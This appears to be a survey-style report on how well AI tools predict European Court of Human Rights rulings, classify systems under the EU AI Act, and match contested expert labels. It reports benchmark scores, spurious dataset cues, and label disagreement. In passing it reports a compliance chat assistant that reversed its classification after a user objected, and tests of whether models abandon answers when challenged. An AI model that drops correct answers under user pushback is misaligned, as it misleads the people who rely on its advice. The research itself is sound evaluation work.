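From 2016 to 2019, every model did much worse on the earlier documents than on the final facts. The two BERT models clearly beat the older technique on the final facts but had no real advantage in forecasting. For 2019, the best forecasting model was right in 67% of cases, while always answering "violation" would have been right in 58%. For 2020, the best model was right in 65% of cases, less than the 67% for always answering "violation".

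Medvedeva and colleagues could not explain why the scores on the final facts fell sharply in 2020. They found nothing unusual in the length or vocabulary of the cases, or in the states involved. So a tool that had worked well for four years could have failed in the fifth without any visible change in its input.

The final facts are slightly longer than the earlier documents, so the researchers shortened them for the support vector machine, but its scores barely changed. They conclude that the ruling affects how the court formulates the facts. That is plausible, but the earlier documents also give only the applicant's side, and the models may have done worse on them partly because they lacked the government's. The cause matters little to someone who wants a forecast, because neither the government's answer nor the court's final wording is available when the forecast is made.

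Medvedeva and McBride reviewed 171 papers on predicting court decisions around the world and found that only 12 used data suitable for forecasting. Of the papers among those 12 that worked from text, only one exceeded 70% accuracy. In that 2020 study, Medvedeva and others forecast the Strasbourg court's decisions from a larger set of the same kind of summary and were right in 75% of cases. The review also includes a 2017 study that forecast the outcomes of German tax appeals from the lower courts' decisions and reached an F1 score of 0.57.

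Forecasts may improve where more documents are public. The US Supreme Court publishes most of the parties' filings. *The Predictable Court* (Stiglitz, 2026) reports that a language model trained on fifteen years of data from that court correctly predicted 82% of the cases in its latest test term. The model learned the preferences of the sitting justices. This approach would be harder to apply in Strasbourg, where panels of three or seven judges, drawn from a much larger court, decide most of the cases that reach a judgment.

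### Predictions that rest on irrelevant cues

Even as measures of classification, the 2019 results were partly due to how the dataset was built. Santosh, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Deconfounding Legal Judgment Prediction for European Court of Human Rights Cases*, found that about 2,600 of the 3,549 training cases labelled "non-violation" were inadmissible applications. The court had rejected these for reasons such as a missed deadline, without deciding whether the state had violated anyone's rights.

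In decisions on inadmissible applications, the facts section usually opens with a standard sentence giving the applicant's name, nationality and lawyer. Full judgments give this information in the procedure section, which the dataset leaves out. As a result, the word "represented" appeared in 68% of the non-violation texts but only 17% of the violation texts. The paragraph numbers also indicated the outcome. A full judgment starts numbering in the procedure section, so the first number in the facts section was about 6 on average for violations and about 2 for non-violations.

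A model could get many cases right by recognising the type of document. When Santosh and colleagues added the word "represented" to the facts of a case in which the court had found a violation, trained models changed their prediction to "non-violation".

To find such cues, the researchers first checked whether the two groups of texts differed in length or in the state accused. To compare vocabulary, they trained small decision trees, programs that sort texts by a short series of questions about their words. They noted which words the trees used, removed them and trained new trees on the rest, and repeated this several times. One of the researchers, an expert on the court, then separated the legally relevant words from the irrelevant ones. The irrelevant words for this task included "represented", "national", "lawyer" and "paragraph".

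Some of these choices are debatable. For a related task, the expert also rejected "religious", reasoning that the word alone does not indicate the content of a legal rule.

Santosh and colleagues deleted the paragraph numbers and removed the other cues through adversarial training. They trained additional classifiers to predict three irrelevant features from the main model's internal representation of the text: the accused state, the length of the text and the presence of the rejected words. They also adjusted the main model to make those predictions worse while keeping its own predictions of the outcome as good as possible.

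The original model had a macro F1 score of 0.81, but this fell to 0.51 when the researchers deleted the paragraph numbers from the test cases. A model trained without the numbers from the start scored 0.83, and one trained to ignore the other cues as well scored 0.82. Because these scores were so close to the original 0.81, nobody could have detected from the usual test score that the original model relied on paragraph numbers.

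Santosh and colleagues measured agreement with experts by calculating which paragraphs had most influenced the model's answer and checking how many of them the expert had marked as pointing to a violation. In the test cases, the overlap was 30% for the original model, barely more than the 28% for paragraphs chosen at random. Removing all the known irrelevant cues raised it to 34%. On the harder task of naming the violated articles, the overlap rose from 40% to 46%, compared with 37% for paragraphs chosen at random. The improvement was consistent but small, and the models probably still relied on irrelevant cues that nobody had found. It is also unclear how high the overlap could go, because two experts might mark different paragraphs.

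The layout problem may also have affected the comparison by Medvedeva and colleagues, who counted applications as non-violations if the court had rejected them as inadmissible on their merits. If the final decisions in those cases had the same standard opening, part of the gap between the results for final facts and those for earlier documents comes from layout rather than the court's hindsight.

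Namazov, Koref and Habernal (2026), in *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques*, rechecked the labels of the 2019 dataset. Only 652 of the 3,549 "non-violation" training cases were genuine, meaning that the court had examined the complaint and found no violation. The others included inadmissible cases and violations that the automatic labelling had missed because the court had worded its conclusion differently. They built a corrected dataset with equal numbers of violations and genuine non-violations, on which LEGAL-BERT reached an F1 score of 0.77. The texts still come from finished decisions, so this score doesn't measure how well the model forecasts outcomes either.

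They also used two techniques to extract the passages that most influenced the model's answers. For ten cases, a legal expert judged whether these passages supported a finding of a violation and whether they were sufficient for one. The passages from one technique did neither in nine cases, and those from the other did neither in seven. Many were unintelligible fragments such as "stated that, based". This may be partly because the extraction techniques can cut a sentence just before the important word, but a lawyer could not use such fragments to check a prediction.

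### Language models in 2025 and 2026

There is not yet evidence that general-purpose language models can forecast this court's decisions. *Universal Legal Article Prediction via Tight Collaboration* (2025) tested whether GPT-4o could identify from the facts which articles of the Convention the applicant had invoked. Its macro F1 score was 0.66, compared with 0.77 for a version of LEGAL-BERT trained on the task. GPT-4o had high recall (0.86) but low precision (0.55), so it named too many articles, much as prompted models flagged too many contract clauses. The task has little practical value, because the court learns from the application which articles are at issue.

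In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues (2026) tested whether GPT-5.4 could predict if the European Court of Human Rights had found a violation of Article 10, which protects freedom of expression. They collected 30 cases published from April 2025 onwards because models in early trials had memorised well-known older ones. They reported results for 22 of the 30. The model received brief instructions, an expert's description of the court's four-step test, or the court's guide to Article 10.

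GPT-5.4 was right in 18 of the 22 cases with the brief instructions, and in 17 with each of the other two sets of instructions. The court had found a violation in 17 cases, so always answering "violation" would also have been right 17 times. Twenty-two cases are too few to show whether the model does better than that.

The experiment has the same flaw as the earlier work, because it took the facts from finished judgments. The model also received a list of the precedents that the court cited in its reasoning, which could hint at the result. About half of the cases were published before the model's training data ended, so that data may have included some of the outcomes. These problems would tend to raise the score, which makes the result even less impressive.

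Raina and colleagues were more interested in the model's reasoning, so three senior law students compared its analysis with the court's and rated how complete each step was. The average rating was between 4.0 and 4.5 out of 5, and the expert's instructions produced the best analyses. But the ratings were almost the same for right and wrong predictions, so a thorough analysis did not indicate that the prediction was correct.

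One of the cases concerned a restriction on printouts and photocopies sent to a prisoner in Türkiye. The court accepted the restriction partly because prison staff could not reasonably check large numbers of loose pages for hidden messages. The model's analysis missed this point. It also relied on a lower court's finding that the restriction was unlawful, although the Turkish Constitutional Court had overturned that finding.

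### Finding patterns and sorting applications

Defenders of outcome prediction do not want it to replace judges. Aletras and colleagues suggested using it to find patterns in the case law and to prioritise applications that probably involve a violation. Chalkidis and colleagues added that human rights organisations could use models to examine whether decisions correlate with bias.

Hindsight is less of a problem when the aim is to find patterns, because a researcher can legitimately study how the court's account of the facts relates to its decisions. Some of the topics in the 2016 study matched trends that lawyers already knew. For example, complaints about long prison sentences usually failed under Article 3, while a state's failure to enforce its own courts' judgments often violated Article 6. These matches show that the method can find real patterns, but not that it finds new ones. Without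 an expert to check the results, researchers could also mistake the word "represented" for a discovery about human rights.

Bex and Prakken argue in *Can Predictive Justice Improve the Predictability and Consistency of Judicial Decision-Making?* (2021) that any useful information such a program gives a judge in an individual case is in its explanation, not its prediction. The fragments that the expert rejected in Namazov and colleagues' study are therefore a more serious problem for this use than an F1 score of 0.77.

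Sorting incoming applications would require real forecasts, and researchers have not tested the proposal on the applications themselves. In 2020 the court dismissed 37,289 applications as inadmissible. Single judges decide most such cases, and the court does not publish those decisions, so the public database contains almost none of the applications that a model trained on it would mainly have to sort. The summaries that Medvedeva and colleagues used exist only for complaints that have already passed the first filter. The court already ranks cases by importance and urgency, so a sorting tool would have to improve on that order. A victim whose application the tool wrongly ranked low would wait even longer for a judgment.

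## Can automated tools tell a company which AI Act rules apply to it?

The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, imposes different duties depending on an AI system's purpose and the company's role in supplying or using it. A company therefore has to classify its own system before it knows which rules to follow. Free online checkers and language models can both suggest a classification. Tests published so far show that many checkers ignore facts that decide the answer, and that good 2026 models answer almost nine in ten questions about the Act correctly. The tests don't show how often checkers or models are right about real systems.

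### What a tool has to decide

A tool first has to establish whether the Act applies, since it does not cover, for example, military systems or systems developed solely for scientific research. Article 5 prohibits certain practices, such as inferring employees' emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons.

Under Article 6, a system is high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of one, that an outside body must assess under EU product law. A system is also high-risk if its use is listed in Annex III, which includes screening job applicants, though some listed uses are exempt. Article 50 imposes transparency duties on certain systems. For example, chatbot users must be told that they are dealing with a machine. Most other systems, such as spam filters, count as minimal risk and face almost no duties. General-purpose AI models have their own rules.

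The categories can overlap. A chatbot that interviews and ranks job applicants is high-risk and also falls under Article 50.

The tool also has to identify the company's role, because providers and deployers have different duties. A provider develops a system and places it on the market, while a deployer uses a system under its own authority. The role is not always obvious. *Are LLM Assistants Regulatory Ready?* (Virgolin, Haszprunar and Regenold, 2026) describes a contractor that runs a region's gas supply. The contractor licenses another company's AI system, trains it further with data from the region and operates it under its own brand name. It may think of itself as a customer, but under Article 25 it can become the provider.

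The rules have also changed since many of the tools appeared. According to the law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus moved the deadlines for high-risk systems to 2027 and 2028. It also added prohibited categories, including "nudifier" apps, which generate intimate images of people without their consent. Their makers had until 2 December 2026 to comply. A checker based on the 2024 text could miss this ban.

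### What the online checkers cover

Tao, Kahraman and colleagues collected 45 AI Act compliance checkers and selected 12 that were publicly accessible, popular and based on the final text of the Act (*An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers*, 2026). They inspected the tools in September 2025. The most popular had an estimated 344,000 visits in May 2026.

Eight of the 12 tools are questionnaires, two are chat assistants, and two analyse technical material such as a model's documentation. Only the chat assistants use AI, and one of them mostly follows a script. Most of the weaknesses that Tao and colleagues found therefore come from how people translated the law into questions, not from language model errors.

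The table shows how many of the 12 checkers cover each part of the Act.

| Subject | Checkers covering it |
|---|---|
| Prohibited practices (Article 5) | 10 |
| Classification as high-risk (Article 6) | 10 |
| Transparency duties (Article 50) | 9 |
| Duties of providers of high-risk systems (Article 16) | 6 |
| Duties of deployers of high-risk systems (Article 26) | 5 |
| Detailed requirements for high-risk systems (Articles 9–15) | 4 or 5 for each article |
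| Assessing the impact on fundamental rights (Article 27) | 3 |
| Registration (Article 49) | 3 |

None of the six questionnaires that adapt to the user's answers covers Articles 9 to 15, which deal with data quality, human oversight, cybersecurity and similar matters. This is partly because some tools are meant only to determine a system's risk level, and these articles matter only after that step. But a user who learns little more than that a system is "high-risk" still doesn't know what to do.

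To compare the results, Tao and colleagues wrote six scenarios: emotion recognition in a workplace, software that screens CVs, an online shop's chatbot, a general-purpose model offered to other developers, a spam filter, and a model used only for research. They completed all eight questionnaires for each scenario, which produced 48 reports. The average report length ranged from 46 words for one tool to more than 1,000 for another.

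All eight questionnaires reported a risk level and some obligations, but only four told users which role they had under the Act, and three had no question about it. This matters most for high-risk systems. A company that only uses CV-screening software might be given the provider's duties, such as writing the technical documentation, which it cannot do. It might also never learn of its own duty to monitor the system.

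The reports were often vague as well. On average, 65% of their sentences contained a hedge such as "may" or "likely", compared with 13% to 23% in collections of mostly scientific text. Tao and colleagues accept some caution because the answer can depend on facts the tool doesn't have, but they object that users often can't tell from the reports which fact is missing. To act on a warning that "obligations may apply", a user would need to know the condition, as in "this is high-risk if you use it to rank applicants".

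Tao and colleagues did not establish the correct legal answer for every output, so their study gives no error rate, though it does include examples of wrong answers.

### One question in place of a legal test

Article 5 bans identifying people by their faces or other physical features only when the identification happens in real time, at a distance, in a place open to the public, and for law enforcement. Even then there are narrow exceptions, such as finding a missing person.

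Suppose a shop uses cameras to recognise known shoplifters as they walk in. The system works in real time, at a distance and in a place open to the public, but this ban does not apply because the shop is acting for itself and not for the police. The system would probably be high-risk, because remote biometric identification is on the Annex III list. Data protection law might still forbid it.

The TÜV Risk Navigator, one of the questionnaires, asked only whether the system performed "real-time biometric identification", and told anyone who selected this that the system was prohibited. To continue, the shop would have had to choose "none of the practices mentioned", which is untrue. A competing checker from the company TRAIL asked about real-time remote identification "in public places for law enforcement", so the shop could answer truthfully and continue.

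The TÜV tool made this mistake even though Tao and colleagues rated it among the three best for features such as user guidance, and its reports contained the fewest hedges.

The chat assistants made other kinds of error. One, a customised version of ChatGPT, wrongly classified a system as prohibited when using GPT-4o, but correctly classified it as high-risk when using GPT-5. In another conversation, an assistant wrongly classified a system as prohibited, then changed its answer to high-risk after the user objected. The new answer was correct, but a user's objection could also lead such an assistant to abandon a correct answer.

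None of the 12 tools checked whether a user's answers were complete or contradicted each other. A user who misunderstands "biometric identification" therefore gets a wrong result even from a well-designed questionnaire.

### Scores by risk level

Davvetas, Papademas and colleagues (2026), in *AI Act Evaluation Benchmark*, built a test of how well language models assign the risk level. They drew flowcharts from the Act of the questions that determine whether a system is prohibited or high-risk. They then wrote a prompt for each of four risk levels and had a language model, gpt-oss-120b, generate 339 short scenarios. Each scenario gives the company's role, the type of system, its input data, its field and its intended use. The reference label for each scenario is the risk level specified in its prompt.

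They tested Mistral Small 3.2, a medium-sized open model, together with a search program that supplied relevant articles of the Act.

| Risk level | Scenarios | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | 70 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.87 |
| High-risk | 86 | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.85 |
| Limited | 84 | 0.51 | 0.88 | 0.65 |
| Minimal | 99 | 0.97 | 0.29 | 0.45 |

The model assigned the correct risk level in 71% of the scenarios. It correctly classified only about 29 of the 99 minimal-risk systems, and the figures imply that it labelled at least 50 of the others "limited". A company that relied on the model would often take on transparency duties that the Act doesn't impose.

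As Davvetas and colleagues explain, the Act describes prohibited and high-risk systems in detail but does not clearly define the two lower levels. Minimal risk is whatever the other levels don't cover. However, Article 50 lists fairly concrete triggers, such as whether a system interacts directly with people or generates synthetic content. The prompt left these triggers out and had the model consider privacy, possible misuse and civil liberties, which are concerns that almost any system raises.

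The label "limited risk" is also doubtful, because it comes from the European Commission's popular picture of the Act as a pyramid with four levels and is not a legal category. Gasiola, Cen and Zufall leave it out of their list in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) because legal scholars have argued that it is not a separate level. Davvetas and colleagues defined it partly by the data governance rules in Article 10, which apply to high-risk systems. They also gave each scenario only one level, so the test has no correct label for the chatbot that ranks applicants. A better test would check separately whether each set of duties applies.

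### Scenarios written by a language model

The high scores for prohibited systems are hard to interpret, because the model that wrote the scenarios already had the answers. One scenario describes a "subconscious influence engine" that nudges shoppers to buy expensive products "without their conscious awareness". This wording closely follows Article 5, which bans subliminal techniques beyond a person's consciousness. A real company would more likely call the same product personalised in-store audio, and a classifier would have to infer its effect on shoppers. The facts sections of Strasbourg judgments have the same problem, because they are also written with hindsight.

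The prompt for prohibited systems also required clear violations that fell under no exception, which excludes the cases where a company most needs advice. A few borderline cases still appear. For example, a system that manipulates social media content to influence voters is labelled high-risk, although Davvetas and colleagues concede that it could be prohibited.

An F1 score of 0.87 therefore mainly shows that one model can recognise a category that another model was prompted to illustrate. Such a benchmark is useful for comparing two versions of a tool, or for ruling out a tool that fails on plain descriptions. It can't show how well a tool would work on a real company's product documents. Davvetas and colleagues say that legal experts still need to validate the data.

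*AIReg-Bench* (Marino, Hunter and colleagues, 2025) compares language models with legal experts on the next step, judging whether a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements. GPT-4.1 mini wrote 120 excerpts of technical documentation for invented systems. Three people with legal training scored each excerpt from 1 (very probably not compliant) to 5 (very probably compliant), and ten language models did the same. Gemini 2.5 Pro came closest to the experts, scoring within one point of their median for all but 7 excerpts. A smaller model, o3-mini, was more lenient than the experts in 54% of cases.

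These results suggest that 2025 models could apply a given article to a tidy description roughly as a group of experts would. They don't show whether a model can find the right article, because the prompt supplied it. The excerpts are also artificial because companies rarely publish such documents, but the experts considered most of the excerpts plausible.

### Newer models and specialist tools

The most recent evidence comes from a challenge that the German company regenold ran in summer 2026. Virgolin and colleagues wrote 110 questions about the Act, some on single definitions and others on realistic situations, and listed the points a correct answer must contain. They tested five specialist assistants and three general-purpose systems. A language model graded the answers, and a human reviewer checked 50 of the grades and agreed with all of them.

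GPT-5.5, combined with a simple search of the Act's text, gave fully correct answers to 89% of the questions. The specialist assistants ranged from 63% to 90%. Two of them beat all the general-purpose systems on the overall score, which also depends on brevity, exact citations and speed, but they were level with GPT-5.5 on correctness alone. A company that buys a specialist tool may get better references to the law, but not necessarily more correct answers.

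Virgolin and colleagues also tested whether the systems would change their answers when challenged. After each answer, a simulated user said it might be wrong and asked again. GPT-5.5 with the search of the Act stayed at 89%, but with a web search it fell from 89% to 85%. The weakest general-purpose system improved, apparently because it corrected mistakes on its second attempt.

Some of the marked errors are debatable. One question asks whether a system that only structures data or removes duplicates for a use listed in Annex III is high-risk. The grading criterion requires a clear no and counts "not necessarily" as wrong, which led to a fail in 45 of 48 gradings. But the exemption for such narrow tasks does not apply if the system profiles people, so "not necessarily" is arguably more accurate. Virgolin and colleagues acknowledge that the criterion may partly reflect its writer's preference.

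Other errors are more serious. Answers to the question about the gas contractor failed in 39 of 48 gradings because they did not point to the duties of both providers and deployers. Even the tool that did best overall left out the deployer's duties. Tools other than simple questionnaires therefore also have difficulty with roles.

The questions are based on the Act as it stood on 1 May 2026, before the Omnibus changed it, so the scores don't measure whether the tools would give the new deadlines.

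### How well do people classify AI systems?

People also find this task hard. In *Navigating the EU AI Act Maze using a Decision-Tree Approach*, Hanif, Constantino Torres and colleagues (2024) asked 16 people who worked in AI-related fields to classify eight systems under the draft Act. Seven of the participants had a legal background. Each participant classified four systems after reading the relevant articles and the other four with a decision tree, a chart of questions that leads to a risk level.

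Hanif and colleagues calculated accuracy only for the four systems that the draft Act made easy to classify, such as a spam filter. Participants gave 21 correct answers out of 32 (66%) without the decision tree and 23 out of 32 (72%) with it, a difference too small to show that the tree helped. Participants with a legal background did better than the others, at 71% without the tree and 79% with it.

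On the four harder systems, participants agreed with one another less when they used the decision tree than without it. One of these systems measured a truck driver's fatigue and played a sound to keep the driver going. Some participants thought this violated human dignity and called it prohibited, while others thought it benefited drivers and called it high-risk. The tree could not settle that disagreement because its questions left the same judgement to the user.

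The participants' 66% and the Mistral model's 71% are not comparable, because the participants classified different systems under an earlier version of the Act. No published experiment has given people and current models the same real systems to classify.

For a later experiment, described in *Self-Service or Not?*, Schnitzer, Hoeving and Zillner (2025) built a web questionnaire based on the final Act and had two legal experts check it. Employees of a company with more than 100,000 staff then used it to classify AI systems from their work. The researchers watched 11 of them and let another 67 work alone. They recorded how confident the employees were and what they found difficult, but not how often their answers were correct.

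Participants did misclassify systems in several cases. When asked about prohibited practices, some considered how their system might be misused, although the question was about its intended use. Others struggled with the term "safety component", which the Act defines differently from the EU's machinery rules. An engineer who knows the machinery definition could apply it here without noticing the error.

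Of the 67 people who worked alone, 21 reported difficulties with particular questions. Nine mentioned the question of whether another EU law requires an outside body to assess the product. An employee cannot answer it from the AI Act alone and needs to know the other law in some detail.

Of the help available, participants opened definitions and worked examples most often. Links to the text of the Act were the least useful. Only 9% clicked to see an expert's contact details, but participants rated this option highest, probably because the few who clicked really needed an expert. Schnitzer and colleagues recommend an official catalogue of classified examples. In May 2026, the Commission published draft guidelines on high-risk classification, with practical examples that future checkers can use.

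### A first orientation for small firms

The best argument for these tools is that many small firms would otherwise get no advice. Marino and colleagues cite estimates that assessing a high-risk system can take up to two and a half days and cost 7,500 euros. Even from an imperfect free questionnaire, a firm that makes a spam filter can learn that it probably needs no such assessment, and a firm that screens job applicants can learn that it should talk to a lawyer before it launches its product.

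One reason the European Commission gave for the Omnibus was that a lack of guidance and compliance tools could raise firms' costs. The Commission has run its own Compliance Checker since October 2025. It offers "indicative assessments", according to the law firm RPC's *EU Commission advances AI Act rollout with new Service Desk*, and the Luxembourg business federation FEDIL recommends it to its members. In August 2026, ACT | The App Association, which represents small technology firms, complained in *What European startups and SMEs should know* that practical support tools were still lacking.

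Tao and colleagues agree that checkers can serve as a first orientation, but warn that relying on them may create a "false sense of compliance". A firm wrongly labelled "minimal risk" has no reason to investigate further, and the people its system affects go without safeguards. A wrong "high-risk" label is more likely to be discovered, because the firm will probably consult someone before spending money on compliance. A "minimal risk" result therefore needs at least as much checking as a "high-risk" one.

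Firms also have an incentive not to check a favourable result. Gasiola and colleagues point out that a lower risk level means fewer duties, and warn of "risk hacking", in which companies adjust their assessments to reach a lower level. A questionnaire makes this easy, because a user who dislikes the result can go back and change an answer. Tao and colleagues recommend that tools record the facts, assumptions and steps behind each result, which would let a reviewer see what the firm had claimed about its system.

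Users cannot tell whether an answer is correct by how professional it sounds. In the regenold challenge, one assistant answered only 63% of the questions fully correctly, but 97% of its answers passed the check for clear and professional language.

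## What is the right answer when lawyers disagree?

Unless a court has ruled on a contract clause, its reference label is a lawyer's prediction of how a court would rule, and another lawyer might predict differently. In both German clause datasets, two lawyers first labelled the clauses separately and disagreed about roughly a quarter of them. They then agreed on common rules for the doubtful ones. A model's score therefore depends partly on whether its answers fit those rules.

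### How AGB-DE got its labels

The five lawyers who labelled AGB-DE came from two German consumer organisations. Before the main work began, one lawyer from each organisation assessed the same small set of clauses, and they agreed in 76% of cases. Braun and Matthes report that every disagreement concerned the interpretation of a statute or a court ruling, never the meaning of a clause.

Many of the disputes were about words that legislators leave vague on purpose. For example, § 308 No. 1a of the Civil Code targets "unreasonably long" payment periods. In the 1970s, letters and bank transfers took several days, so a period that was reasonable then may be too long now. The vague wording lets courts adjust the rule without new legislation, but until they do, two competent lawyers can apply it differently.

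The team added agreed interpretations of such provisions to the labelling instructions. Where doubt remained, for instance because courts had ruled differently, the lawyers always chose the interpretation that favoured the consumer. A single lawyer then labelled each clause, so there is no figure for how often the lawyers would have agreed on the final labels. Braun and Matthes would have preferred several lawyers per clause but could not afford them. Even with one, the collection cost about 110,000 euros, or roughly 29 euros per clause.

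For the employment dataset, two lawyers from a small business-law firm agreed on 72.6% of a first 100 clauses. After settling on a common standard, they agreed on 96.4% of 300 clauses from other contracts. They then divided the remaining clauses, about 800, between them.

The increase shows that two lawyers can learn to apply the same standard consistently, but it is weaker evidence that the standard is correct. Two lawyers would also agree most of the time if they both called every doubtful clause void, or if they both called every doubtful clause valid.

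### What a score against these labels measures

A high score on AGB-DE means that a model usually gives the answer a consumer protection lawyer gave between 2021 and 2023, with doubts resolved in the consumer's favour. This is useful to a consumer organisation looking for terms to challenge, but not enough for a company that wants to know how likely it is to lose in court. If courts are divided on a clause, AGB-DE labels it void, and a model that follows the courts that upheld it is marked wrong.

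Braun and Matthes warn that their lawyers may interpret the law more favourably to consumers than a lawyer at a large corporation would. They also think it quite possible that a court would reject some of the labels.

Lawyers who advise employers may lean the other way, because their clients want to know which terms they can keep. The first tests on the employment clauses may show this. GPT-4o flagged 43 of 90 clauses as void or unfair, but the business lawyers had marked only 12 of them. The model's explanations tended to favour the employee, although its prompt was to act as a business lawyer. Wardas and Matthes treat this as a bias in the model, and they may be right. But a lawyer who represents employees might have agreed with some of the 31 flags counted as false alarms. Finding out how many would require a second set of labels, for example from trade union lawyers.

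### Agreement by chance

When void clauses are rare, a high percentage of agreement is weak evidence that lawyers agree on which clauses are void. In an invented example, two lawyers review the same 100 clauses and each calls five of them void. Even if they choose no clause in common, they agree on 90 of the 100.

| | Lawyer B: void | Lawyer B: valid |
|---|---|---|
| Lawyer A: void | 2 | 3 |
| Lawyer A: valid | 3 | 92 |

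The lawyers agree on 94 clauses, yet B accepts only two of the five that A calls void. Cohen's kappa is a statistic that corrects for the agreement two people would reach by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two lawyers review the same 100 clauses and each calls five void, they might agree on 94. Had they picked their five at random, the expected agreement would be 0.05 × 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.95, or about 0.905. Kappa corrects for this chance agreement. It is 1 when agreement is perfect and 0 when it is no better than chance. Here it is (0.94 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905), or about 0.37. *High Agreement and High Prevalence* (2017) gives a common rule of thumb that counts values above 0.6 as high agreement and values below 0.4 as poor. If each lawyer had called half of the clauses void and they had still agreed on 94, kappa would be 0.88.

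Real legal datasets show the same effect. In *Deciphering disagreement in the annotation of EU legislation* (2024), three law students marked prohibitions, powers and other elements in 200 provisions. Prohibitions and powers were both rare. The students agreed on prohibitions 95% of the time, but their agreement was only 0.49 when corrected for chance with a measure similar to kappa. For powers, they agreed 89% of the time, and the corrected figure was 0.25.

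The 76% agreement is not enough to calculate kappa for AGB-DE, because kappa also depends on how many clauses each lawyer called void, but it could not have exceeded about 0.55. In the other 24% of the sample, exactly one of the two lawyers called the clause void, whereas only 4.8% of the finished collection carries that label. Either the sample contained unusually many doubtful clauses, or the discussion changed the lawyers' approach considerably. For the employment clauses, kappa rose from roughly 0.2 to 0.9, assuming that both lawyers used the three labels about as often as they appear in the finished dataset.

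Kappa can also mislead by being low when experts almost always agree. In *Where Experts Disagree, Models Fail*, Floro, Dhorasoo and colleagues (2026) asked legal experts whether passages from French judgments applied a particular article of the Civil Code without naming it. In a control group of 100 passages that a model had rejected, one expert answered "no" every time and the other 98 times. They agreed on 98% of the passages, but kappa is zero because, given how often each answered "no", 98% agreement would be expected by chance. A dataset should therefore include the full table of who chose which label, as Floro and colleagues provide for their main data.

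### Which facts decide a case?

Experts can also disagree about why an outcome is right. Xu, Santosh and colleagues (2023), in *From Dissonance to Insights*, gave two human rights lawyers the facts of 40 cases from the European Court of Human Rights. For each article the applicant had invoked, the lawyers predicted the outcome and highlighted the words that supported their prediction. The average case had 2,764 words, and one lawyer highlighted an average of 485 words per article while the other highlighted 373. Word-by-word agreement between their highlights had an average kappa of 0.24.

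Some of this disagreement came from the task itself. Article 6 contains many separate rights, and the lawyers did not know which of them the applicant had relied on. Their agreement (kappa) was 0.15 for that article and 0.26 for the others. It was only 0.09 for complaints, mostly secondary, that the court's own database had left out. More precise instructions would probably have helped in both situations.

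The models that Xu and colleagues tested agreed with each lawyer at a kappa of only about 0.1. That is poor, but the lawyers agreed with each other at only 0.24, which is a more realistic benchmark than a perfect 1. The same caution applies to Santosh and colleagues' comparison with a single expert.

### Split votes and disputed labels

Judges who vote on a case have seen the same file and heard the same arguments, so their disagreements are harder to attribute to unclear instructions. Xu, Santosh and colleagues (2024), in *Through the Lens of Split Vote*, collected the Strasbourg judges' votes on about 17,600 complaints, counting each article in a case separately. About 7% of the votes were split. In roughly 60% of the split votes in seven-judge chambers, a single judge dissented.

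A trained version of LEGAL-BERT reached an F1 score of 0.69 on the unanimous votes and 0.54 on the split ones. The second figure is less certain, because the test set contained only 112 split votes.

A lower score on hard cases would matter less if users could recognize those cases by the model's low confidence. A model is well calibrated if, for example, about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct. A standard adjustment reduced the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 24 percentage points to 3. But the model's confidence still did not match how the judges' votes split, and training it on the share of votes for each side, instead of the final verdict, barely helped. So a lawyer could not use the model's confidence to tell a four-to-three decision from a six-to-one.

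The French study found a similar link between expert disagreement and model errors. The researchers deliberately made its 1,015 pairs of passages and articles difficult by keeping only pairs that OpenAI's o3 model had accepted as matches. Two experts agreed on 66.6% of them (a kappa of 0.33), and a third expert decided the other 339. The best combination of models reached an F1 score of 0.70, and two-thirds of its false positives were pairs on which the first two experts had disagreed.

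That is less striking than it sounds, because the third expert rejected 314 of the disputed pairs, and these make up 56% of all pairs labelled "no". False alarms spread at random would therefore fall on disputed pairs more than half the time. The concentration is still real and appeared in all ten models that Floro and colleagues evaluated. Some of these errors may also be due more to the third expert than to the models. The second expert had accepted 681 pairs and the first only 508, and the third sided with the stricter first expert in 73.5% of the disputes. A more lenient third expert would have accepted some of the pairs now counted as false alarms.

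### Four standards for scoring a model

A later court ruling has the most authority, and researchers can obtain it with little effort if the court publishes it. But courts rule on very few clauses, and those are not typical. The consumer organisations behind AGB-DE, for example, took legal steps only against the terms they considered most harmful.

Even a court's judgment does not always settle which answer is right. *Label Indeterminacy in AI & Law* (Steging and Zbiegień, 2025) points out that nobody knows how a court would have decided a case that the parties settled, or how a higher court would have decided one that nobody appealed. The paper compares nine ways of treating such uncertain outcomes, using 5,902 Strasbourg chamber judgments on Article 6 and 191 from the Grand Chamber, the court's highest body. One method kept the chamber's verdict, another kept only unanimous judgments, and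 a third counted a single vote for a violation as a violation. For one case, the predicted probability of a violation ranged from 0.02 to 0.93 depending on the method. The models were barely better than guessing, so poor training probably explains some of that range. But using verdicts as labels is still a choice that can change a model's predictions.

If there is no ruling, several lawyers can vote or discuss the clause until they agree. This reduces individual mistakes but takes a lot of work. For *MAUD* (2023), a dataset of merger agreements, teams of three law students agreed on each answer, and an experienced lawyer then reviewed it. The project took more than 10,000 hours of mostly volunteer work, and the reviewing lawyers estimated that they agreed with the students about 80% of the time.

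Many projects instead let one senior person settle disputes. In *Mining Legal Arguments to Study Judicial Formalism* (2025), this arbiter could overrule the two original readers even after they had agreed on a solution. One risk is that the arbiter imposes his own interpretation. In the study of EU legislation, the arbiter was supposed to correct only clear mistakes, but agreement afterwards was so close to perfect that the researchers suspected he had gone further.

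A majority of lawyers from similar organisations can share the same bias. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) separates disagreements caused by unclear instructions from "reasonable pluralism", where experts differ at a deeper level. Its method uses the first kind to improve the instructions and sends the second to a larger group of experts. A larger group makes the result depend less on who was asked, but the label still leaves out the minority's view.

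Researchers can preserve disagreement by recording every expert's answer. In *Hate Speech According to the Law* (2024), three experts assessed whether posts were prosecutable under Greek law. Their average agreement was only 0.19, so the researchers used four grades, from "prosecutable" if all three said yes to "not prosecutable" if none did. This method requires several experts for every item, and even three give only a rough picture of opinion in the profession. It also doesn't tell a company whether to delete a disputed clause, but it would preserve information that legal datasets usually lose. In *I beg to differ*, Braun (2023) found that every dataset he analysed had removed all traces of disagreement from its labels.

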